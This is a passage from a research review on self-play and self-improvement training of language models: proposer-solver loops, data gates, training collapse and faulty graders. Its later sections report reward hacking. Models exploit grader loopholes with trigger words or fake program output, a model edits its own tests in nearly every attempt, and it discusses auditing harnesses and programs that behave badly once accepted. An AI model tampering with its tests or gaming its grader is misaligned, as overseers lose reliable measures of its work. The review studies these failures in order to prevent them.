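Researchers have recently begun to train language models by self-play on games, usually to improve their general reasoning. An early system, SPAG, used the word game Adversarial Taboo with what *SPADE* (2026) describes as a zero-sum objective. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which is poker with a three-card deck. One model plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which side it is on.

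After 400 training steps on all three games, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems from those tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points. Liu and colleagues also tried training against fixed opponents, including a Gemini model. A fixed opponent makes J(θ, θ′) a fixed target, but this training worked less well than self-play because the model learned to exploit the opponent's habits.

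Self-play needed one correction to remain stable. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so comparing every reward with one shared average reinforces ordinary moves by the first player and discourages ordinary moves by the second. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average for each side of each game. Without the separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and left its thinking blank. The rules were fixed and correct throughout, so the collapse came from how the program used the rewards.

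The gains on reasoning tests don't show whether a model is cycling between strategies. A model could cycle at poker and still get better at calculating odds, which would help it in mathematics. A high win rate against a few fixed opponents would not establish this either, as KataGo's record shows. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games, where nobody is likely to know the best strategy in advance.

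Kuhn poker is small enough for an exact test, with only 12 situations in which a player must decide what to do. At every checkpoint, researchers could sample the model's choices in each situation to estimate their probabilities, then use these to calculate the model's exploitability. If exploitability stayed high while each checkpoint kept beating the one before, the model would be cycling.

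## What if the grader is fixed but the model writes the problems?

In a proposer-solver loop, the model writes problems as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Even if a program grades every answer correctly, the problems can become easier, stranger or more alike during training. One of the conditions for steady improvement under a fixed reward is that the mix of prompts stays the same, and such a loop breaks it.

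### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a loop of this kind around Python. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver sees only part of it. The solver must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program from a description and some examples.

For the first two types of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the loop uses Python to do the rest:

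1. Python runs the program. If it raises an error, returns nothing or uses certain risky packages, the loop discards the problem.
2. Python runs the program again, and the loop discards the problem if the two outputs differ.
3. The output becomes the answer key.
4. When the solver replies, Python compares its predicted output with the key, or runs the program on its suggested input.

The solver's reward for a given answer to a given problem is therefore fixed and external, but the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. The solver attempts each new problem several times, and the proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of correct attempts, except that it earns nothing if the solver always fails. It also earns nothing if the solver always succeeds, since s is then 1.

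Suppose the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, which earns the proposer 0.75. If training raises this to six in eight, the same problem earns 0.25, and once the solver always succeeds, it earns nothing. This target moves by design, so that the problems become harder as the solver improves. (Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.)

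The loop started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. The solver's success rate during training could not have shown this progress, because the problems were changing too.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied what keeps such a loop stable. They distinguish the rewards from the data gate, which filters the model-written problems before they are used for training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both problem writer and solver on two tasks, for up to 700 steps.

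In the first task, the solver predicts the printed output of a Python program. The second task uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), SUB(y, x)) means "x − y if x is greater than y, otherwise y − x". Any expression that runs gives exactly one whole number.

Pu and colleagues varied three parts of the loop:

- **The solver's reward.** A true reward is 1 if the answer matches the output that the program really produces, and 0 otherwise. An agreement reward is the share of the solver's 16 sampled answers that match the answer in question, including itself.
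- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts. The loop compares those attempts either with the real output or with the output that the proposer claimed.
- **The gate.** When it is on, a Python program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. An expression in the artificial language must give a number for each of 25 test inputs. When the gate is off, every proposal in a readable format enters.

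Before training, the model was right on about 14% of the Python test problems and 53% of the artificial ones. The table shows its accuracy after training.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | True | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | True | 0.2% | 50% |
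| Off | Claimed output | True | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

All three combinations tested with the gate learned Python well, and all four without it collapsed. Pu and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, in which the gate is on, the proposer's reward uses claimed outputs, and the solver gets the true reward.

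### Two routes to collapse

Solvers trained on agreement failed much as models trained by majority vote on a fixed set of problems did. Within about 200 steps on the Python task, the solver's samples nearly always agreed with each other and were nearly always wrong.

Solvers with a true reward failed because, without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details the solver couldn't know. For example, a program may print a set of words, which Python can list in a different order on each run. The answer key records only one order, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still earn 0. As such programs fill the training pool, the reward no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

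The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. The formula, as Pu and colleagues write it, lacks Absolute Zero's rule that a problem nobody solves earns nothing, so a program with an unpredictable output would earn the proposer almost the full reward.

In the artificial language, which has no such programs, the solvers with a true reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. Removing the gate still admits expressions that fail, such as divisions by zero. These are probably harmless under a true reward, because no answer is correct and every sample earns 0. Under an agreement reward, samples that give the same meaningless answer can still earn 1.

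Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver trained on agreement without a gate, checking the proposer's problems against real outputs made the Python collapse faster. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to reach a false consensus. But elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which conflicts with that explanation. The final results on the artificial language don't fit the paradox either, since accuracy there was 38% with real outputs and 18% with claimed ones. Each combination was run only once, so the difference in speed could be due to chance.

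### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues let a share of the failing programs through the gate to test how strict it must be. They used the agreement reward for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer.

| Failing programs admitted | Final accuracy on Python |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The first column gives the leak rate, which is the share of failing programs that enter the training pool. The share of bad programs in the pool also depends on how often the proposer's programs fail. If half of them fail, a 20% leak makes one in six of the admitted programs bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leak makes almost two in three bad. A proposer that drifts towards failing programs therefore contaminates the pool more and more, even at a constant leak rate. This may be why accuracy fell so suddenly between leak rates of 20% and 40%.

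Signs of trouble appeared earlier in the training data. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. A developer who watched only an average over several kinds of test would have noticed the collapse late. At a 40% leak, that average was 32.9%, up from 31.3% at the start, even though accuracy at predicting outputs was almost zero.

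In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

### Is it the gate or the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines stability. The best evidence is the gated run in which neither reward used real outputs. The solver received no feedback on whether its answers were correct, yet its accuracy on Python rose from 14% to 67%.

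However, the gate itself runs an external program. In that run, Python had confirmed that every problem in the pool had a definite answer, so the outside check was on the problems instead of the answers. The experiment shows that such a check can be enough, but not that a loop can work without any outside check.

Results in the artificial language also contradict the claim that the reward doesn't matter. Without a gate, solvers reached 50% and 58% with a true reward, compared with 38% and 18% with an agreement reward. The test had 150 questions, so the 58% run answered only three fewer correctly than the weakest gated run. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate because it cannot produce ambiguous outputs. That explains why the true reward was safe, but not why the agreement reward failed in the same language.

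A gate is not always enough either. Majority voting collapsed on DAPO, whose competition questions would presumably pass a test for definite answers. Predicting the output of a short program may be less prone to collapse, because careful tracing leads different samples to the same correct answer. Pu and colleagues tested only one model, for at most 700 steps. Majority voting can take longer than that to collapse, so the gated runs with an agreement reward might have failed later.

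### A gate made from the solver's own votes

A developer who has no program to check the problems may use the solver instead. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did this for mathematics written in ordinary language. They trained two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver. For each question, the solver writes ten answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

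1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. This reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The gate then keeps only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers match.

Huang and colleagues tracked the solver's performance over successive rounds at three model sizes, and at each size it improved at first and then declined. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and Qwen3-4B-Base peaked after three. When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, its pseudo-labels were less accurate, and it also peaked after the first round.

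As the questions became harder, the share of pseudo-labels that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. But wrong labels do not fully explain why performance declined. In a separate check of label quality, the smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol check samples of 200 questions for contradictions, missing conditions and ambiguous definitions. In the first round, 76.5% of the questions were valid, meaning they had none of these faults. By the fifth round, only 39.5% were valid, and among the questions that passed R-Zero's gate, only 28% were.

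The gate made the training data worse. An ambiguous question can split the solver's answers evenly between two readings, and then it passes the gate and earns the proposer the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues had expected the gate to remove ambiguous questions because answers to them would rarely agree.

Li and colleagues measured the harm from invalid questions by training Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The first version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired in the second. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 46.5% after training on the faulty set and 49.9% after training on the repaired one.

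Their own system, R-Quest, adds a better gate. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to reject invalid questions by training on examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The loop then discards any question that most of the solver's samples reject. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward for repeating a type of problem.

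| Qwen3-4B-Base, average of seven mathematics tests | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Best round | 49.1% (third) | 51.9% (tenth) |
| After ten rounds | 34.6% | 51.9% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answers were correct on only 2% of the valid questions in the sample, compared with 55% for R-Quest. R-Quest still trains on pseudo-labels from majority votes, so improving the gate stabilised the loop without an external grader for answers. This supports Pu and colleagues' emphasis on the data. But the gate relied on outside help, and examples labelled by the stronger model made up a tenth of the solver's data in every round. In a five-round comparison, the best score was 51.6% when the part of the model that judges validity kept learning from outside labels, and 49.9% when Li and colleagues froze it.

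### Valid problems that teach little

A proof checker prevents wrong labels, but it doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a loop in which Lean checks every proof. Starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, they tried to prove as many of 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes an easier, related theorem. The proposer gets a higher reward for theorems that the solver proves only occasionally.

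With this reward alone, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements. Nearly all of them ended in several claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. The solver proved more of these theorems than of the proposer's earlier ones, but this did not help it prove more targets.

Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model with some extra training on the format of its scores. The Guide gives high scores to theorems that are clearly stated and relevant to the target, and the loop multiplies the proposer's reward by this score. The proposed theorems then stayed about as simple as the targets. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model did with four attempts per target.

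The Guide had a modest effect on the number of proofs. Curves fitted to the results predict that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. When the proposer had neither a target nor the Guide, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. These figures count every theorem proved at least once, so they can level off but cannot fall.

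Changing the proposer's reward can produce other kinds of useless problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on its new theorem would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a theorem already proved. The proposer sees that earlier theorem, and 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of it by iteration 75. Many differed only in the names of variables. Lean correctly accepted the proofs. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed reduced the copying.

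*CompassPlay* also compared Absolute Zero's reward with no proposer reward at all, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reward for difficulty raised average coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9%, but mathematics accuracy was about the same, at 47.7% with it and 48.0% without. A reward based on 32 outside mathematics problems did better on both, with 58.4% and 50.4%. (The result without a proposer reward comes from a single run, and the others are averages of three.)

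When a model writes its own code-repair problems, the bugs can be valid but unlike those programmers encounter. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues had a model introduce bugs into programs and then fix them, with unit tests as the only check. The bugs became harder but less realistic, because unit tests can't check whether a programmer would make the same mistake, only whether the program works.

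### Running out of new problems

Even with valid problems and correct grading, a self-training loop needs a supply of new problems. In Pu and colleagues' best Python run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new programs. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored programs, and stopped improving after about step 440. Late in a similar run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool. Loosening the gate did not help, because it admitted many more programs only at leak rates where training had already collapsed.

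Freezing the proposer causes a different shortage. When Bailey and colleagues froze it, the solver soon learned to prove most of what the proposer could write, so each round had fewer theorems of a useful difficulty. The solver still proved more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning, but fewer than with a proposer that kept learning.

A learning proposer can also get too little reward if the solver becomes too predictable. With one popular training algorithm, Bailey and colleagues' solver soon gave nearly the same proof on every attempt, so it either always succeeded or always failed on a given theorem. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

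Repetition is hard to detect when the wording varies. In R-Zero, the five most common types of question made up 17% of the solver's training data in the first round and 69% in the fifth, according to Li and colleagues. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing the wording of questions. In the fifth round, this split the most common type into 22 groups, so each question received only a small penalty.

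*R-Diverse* (2026) also shows that a penalty that compares questions only within a batch lets the proposer alternate between a few types from one round to the next, as players can cycle between moves in rock-paper-scissors. *OCNR* addresses this by storing past problems and rewarding the proposer for problems that a detector does not recognise, which resembles training against past opponents. In Li and colleagues' five-round comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, both methods reached a slightly higher peak than R-Zero, at 49.8% and 49.6% against 49.1%.

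A new problem may contain nothing that the solver can learn, so variety alone is not enough. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper, argues that many loops level off because they produce more data without more learnable information. Li and colleagues found that a stricter check for novelty can even hold the solver back. When they compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, repetition fell further, but so did accuracy. They suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed to practise.

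## What can still go wrong when the grader is fixed and external?

With a fixed, external grader, the reward target does not shift with the policy's mistakes. But training can still damage the policy, and the grader can be wrong. Some models can also alter the grader, for example by editing a test file.

### A coding model that improved and then collapsed

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming problems. A program ran each solution and returned a pass or a fail. Neither this grader nor the mix of problems changed. The share of solutions that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

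That result came from a single run. Lin also trained chains of ten 20-step campaigns, with each campaign starting from the model the previous one produced, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, share of solutions that passed | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point in a campaign, on average | 34.3% | 36.9% |
| End of a campaign, on average | 16.6% | 20.4% |
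| End of the whole chain | 11.8% | 20.7% |

The gap between peak and end was 16.5 points under GRPO, almost as large as the 17.6 points under REINFORCE. GRPO did better over the whole chain because in each campaign the model kept more of what it had learned in the previous one. With both algorithms, the model still finished below the 25% it scored before training.

The size of these declines is uncertain because Lin's readings are noisy. The peak is the highest of about 20 readings, so on average it would exceed the last one even if the model never got worse. If independent readings varied around a constant average with a standard deviation of 9 points, the expected gap would be about 17 points. A separate evaluation after five REINFORCE campaigns gave 41.5%, but the end-of-campaign figure was 12.3%. When Lin resumed the 200-step run, the final reading was 81% from the peak checkpoint and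 0% from a collapsed one, but the averages over the 20 new steps were 27% and 24%.

Researchers other than Lin have seen similar collapses. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used rule-based rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Three popular algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, all collapsed partway through training.

### How updates damage the policy

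One suspected cause is a loss of output diversity. A correct grader gives every correct solution the same reward, but common solutions turn up in more samples and therefore get more reinforcement. Suppose a model writes correct solution A with probability 0.3, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and wrong solutions otherwise. In a simplified setting where each kind of solution has its own adjustable weight, one average policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 raises A to 0.38 and B to 0.11, so A goes from 3 times as common as B to 3.4 times. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that under GRPO, the correct solution that starts out most common eventually displaces all the others.

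If nothing else changed, a model that always writes A would still earn the full reward on that problem. But if a later update on other problems makes A less reliable, training can't reinforce B instead, because the model no longer samples it. Lin's REINFORCE runs could also narrow for another reason, which is that they did not subtract the group's average reward. When all 16 samples for a problem pass, the update makes each of them more probable at the expense of correct programs that weren't sampled. This effect averages out to zero over all possible samples, but chance can still narrow the policy in a particular run. Lin attributes the collapse to narrowing, but this is an interpretation, since the experiments tracked only the pass rate.

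As outputs become more alike, more groups of samples earn identical rewards and contribute nothing to the update. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all the samples are correct in 85% of its 16-sample groups, and if it solves the problem 1% of the time, all are wrong in the same share. *Checking the Checkers* notes that groups with identical rewards are common even with a correct grader.

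A few rare failures in the groups that still contribute can then dominate the update. If 15 of 16 samples pass, GRPO divides each sample's difference from the group average by a small standard deviation, which gives the lone failure a weight of −3.87 and each success a weight of 0.26.

Oversized updates are a related problem. Programs often make several updates from one batch of outputs, so the policy that they adjust is no longer the one that wrote the batch. To correct for this, they multiply each output's weight by the ratio u, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when sampled. To prevent large changes, they also limit u to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and use the smaller of

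u × A and (u limited to 0.8–1.2) × A

where A is the output's weight, positive for better-than-average outputs and negative for worse ones. (In practice, most programs do this for each token.)

The limit works when A is positive, because the expression stops growing once u reaches 1.2. If A is −1 and the output has become ten times as probable since sampling, the two values are −10 and −1.2. The expression takes the smaller value, −10, so the limit does not apply and the push against this output is ten times its normal size. According to Liu and colleagues, a few bad samples can produce huge gradients this way and wreck the model.

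Their experiments support this explanation. GRPO remained stable when they also capped u at 3 for negative weights, or when they penalised each update for moving too far from the previous policy. Removing u also avoided the collapse, but with no limit on the updates, the responses shrank to trivial text that earned the formatting reward.

The software can cause a similar mismatch even before the first update. Developers often use one program to sample outputs quickly and another to compute gradients. Given the same weights, the two may calculate slightly different probabilities because they round numbers or order the arithmetic differently. If each token's probability is off by about 1% in a random direction, the probability of a 10,000-token output will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. The samples then don't quite come from the policy that the second program is training, which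 breaks one of the conditions for an unbiased gradient. Lin's REINFORCE runs didn't correct for these differences.

A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, did not help in Lin's experiments. In each of three successive 50-step campaigns, the pass rate reached at least 94% with or without the penalty, then fell. It ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with a strong penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one.

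### What the developer sees

When a correct grader scores the training problems, the measured reward is the true performance on them, so a collapse shows up in the reward curve. A collapse also means the updates are not following the gradient properly, because small enough unbiased steps would raise the average reward.

Under self-grading, the reward usually rises during a collapse. *Checking the Checkers* cites a majority-vote run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward increased.

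A developer with a correct grader can use the training reward to decide when to stop, whereas one who relies on majority votes needs some separately labelled problems. Lin tried a rule that returned to the best checkpoint after each campaign and shortened the next campaign. With REINFORCE, this raised the pass rate at the end of the chain from 11.8% to 22.2%, averaged over three seeds. With GRPO, the rule slightly improved two chains, but the third fell to zero in its last campaign.

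If the grader makes mistakes, the reward can rise during a collapse here too.

### Graders that err at a constant rate

Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in different forms. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs.

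Rad and colleagues work out what such errors do to training if their rates stay constant. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The result depends mainly on the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Take a grader that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is

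0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

The constant 0.2 has no effect on the gradient, which is 0.7 times the gradient of the true objective. The updates therefore point in the right direction but are 30% shorter. In the two-answer model with a step size of 1, p rises from 0.40 to 0.52 after two updates with a perfect grader, and to 0.53 after three updates with this grader.

If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and on average the policy does not improve. If J is negative, as with a grader that accepts 30% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this change of direction at J = 0 by adding errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. They concluded that when J is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

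In practice, training has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Rad and colleagues' model reached 20.8% without grader errors. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when the grader mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. A KL penalty towards the starting model can also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If β is 0.5 and p starts at 0.40, p settles at 0.83 with a perfect grader and 0.73 when J is 0.7.

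Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random grading errors on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. For a random share of prompts, they reversed every test result for all the model's samples. With up to 20% of prompts reversed, Qwen3-8B's average score on other problems was within one percentage point of its score without errors. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The current version of the paper sets no general threshold, though later papers often cite the research for a tolerance of 15%.

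Reversing the rewards for a whole group does fairly little harm. At rates below 50%, it shortens the expected update without changing its direction, like the random flips that Wilson and colleagues tested. If every sample in a group is correct, reversing them all still gives identical rewards and no update. Reversing individual samples can instead leave a single correct sample marked as a failure, with a large weight. In two-seed runs, the peak score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, and 0.864 with 10% of samples reversed.

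Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time a prompt came up, so they tended to cancel out over time, whereas real graders usually repeat the same errors.

### When the policy changes the error rate

A grader's error rate can change even when its rule is fixed, because the error rate also depends on which outputs the policy writes. Suppose that on a hard problem, 1% of a model's outputs are correct, 4% are wrong but pass the tests, and 95% fail the tests. Training rewards the first two groups equally. If it raises their probabilities in equal proportion until no outputs fail, 20% of outputs will be correct and 80% will be wrong but pass. The share of wrong outputs that pass the tests will have risen from about 4% to 100%.

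| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 20% |
| Wrong but accepted | 4% | 80% |
| Wrong and rejected | 95% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 100% |
| J | 0.96 | 0 |

An audit before training would have rated the grader excellent. By the end of training, it accepts everything the policy writes, although nobody has changed its code. The policy is more accurate than before, but its accuracy can't exceed 20% because the reward no longer favours correct outputs. The real outcome could be worse, since policy-gradient updates favour whichever accepted output is more common, and the wrong one could eventually replace the correct one.

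In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested faulty graders on sums of decimal numbers, for which they could always compute the right answer. They added different faults to a correct grader and trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base against it. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every output then earned the full reward, so training stalled.

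Other faulty graders accepted any output that contained a particular word, whether or not the answer was right. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with it and mostly continued to reason correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct grader. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like a Python program followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

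To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether outputs with the trigger were initially better or worse than the model's average. A trigger that is common at the start and goes with worse answers tends to cause collapse, while one that goes with better answers tends to cause a plateau. A rare trigger that goes with worse answers usually becomes even rarer during training and has little effect. The grader's average error rate does not capture these differences. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained model was worse.

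Wrong rejections are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. One grader rejected every answer it classified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

The effect of a wrong answer key also depends on the policy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong label only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. If the key lists 17 and the model never answers 17, every sample earns 0 and nothing changes. Rahman and colleagues tested the more dangerous case by replacing correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama on the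 same subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it apparently learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

### Weak test suites in practice

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately. It is less clear whether policies also find the errors that real test suites contain. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for 250 MBPP problems, the original set with about three tests per problem and an extended set with about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with each set, using five random seeds, and evaluated the resulting models with extended tests on new problems.

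The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. They passed 2,821 outputs that failed the extended tests. In Zhang's audit, about 48% of these outputs were wrong, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. Yet the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps of training, and it had not grown when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. The share probably did not grow because each problem's tests missed different bugs, so no single habit could earn the reward on every problem, as starting with "Certainly" could. Zhang studied small models in short runs and does not claim that the result holds beyond them.

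A policy can do more damage when one trick works on many problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a set of logic puzzles in which the model is supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The measured and true rewards began to diverge around step 250. They did not diverge with a stricter checker that closed this loophole.

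Larger programming tasks may offer more ways to pass the tests with wrong code than MBPP does. The same review reports that for 28.5% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This shows that the errors exist, but the attacker was searching for them, whereas a policy has to come across them in training. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that for graders with a reference answer or test suite, a shift in error rates during training is still mostly a hypothesis.

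Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. Using a correct grader occasionally during training can also help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step largely prevented a plateau, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse.

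### Graders that the model can edit

A coding model often works in the same file system as its tests. If it can edit them, its output includes those edits as well as the program. The target is still fixed if the developer restores the original tests before each attempt, because the same program and edits then always earn the same reward. But it is no longer external, because the reward depends partly on code the model wrote. If the edits carry over to later attempts, the target isn't fixed either.

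In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave Phi-4-mini-instruct write access to its tests during training. By the end, the model tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and honestly solved 1.2% of new problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access. The measured reward rose during this training, much as it does under self-grading.

Such access does not always lead to tampering. *Checking the Checkers* cites another study in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests when they had seen no examples of it beforehand. Tampering becomes more likely when honest solutions rarely earn a reward.

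The obvious remedy is to remove the access, but this is harder when a system also has to improve the software around the model. *CoHARL* (2026) trains a coding agent while rewriting its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its attempts. A new harness could expose the hidden tests, so an audit checks every proposed version. The audit rejected all six proposals deliberately written to gain access to the tests, and an inspection of five accepted versions found no such access. These numbers are small, and the audit could still miss some attempts.

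### Accepted updates that make the model worse

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic test can correctly identify improvements among all possible programs, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding all these problems by testing each new version of a model and keeping only those that pass. Suppose a test always finishes and accepts exactly the programs that improve on the current one. Someone could then write a program that runs the test on itself and behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the test would be wrong about it either way. Adding randomness to the test or hiding its code does not remove this limit, although hiding the code makes such a program harder to write.

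A time limit blocks this particular trick. If the test runs every candidate for a fixed number of steps, a candidate that tries to run the whole test inside itself will not finish in time. The test can then measure performance within the time limit with perfect accuracy.

Repeated updates can still make the program worse. In a six-task version of the paper's example, the benchmark has a time limit, and the starting program solves all six tasks but too slowly to score. Each new version solves one task faster and stops solving another.

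| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Solved with unlimited time (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every update passes the test because the measured score rises each time. The proof shows that such a sequence of updates can exist, but not that training is likely to find one.

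In this example, version 0 would score 6 and version 1 would score 5 under a longer time limit, so the test would reject the first update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* therefore recommends a short limit for routine checks and an occasional evaluation with a longer one. It is not yet known how quickly the true score could fall between the longer evaluations if the updates adapted to the evaluation schedule.
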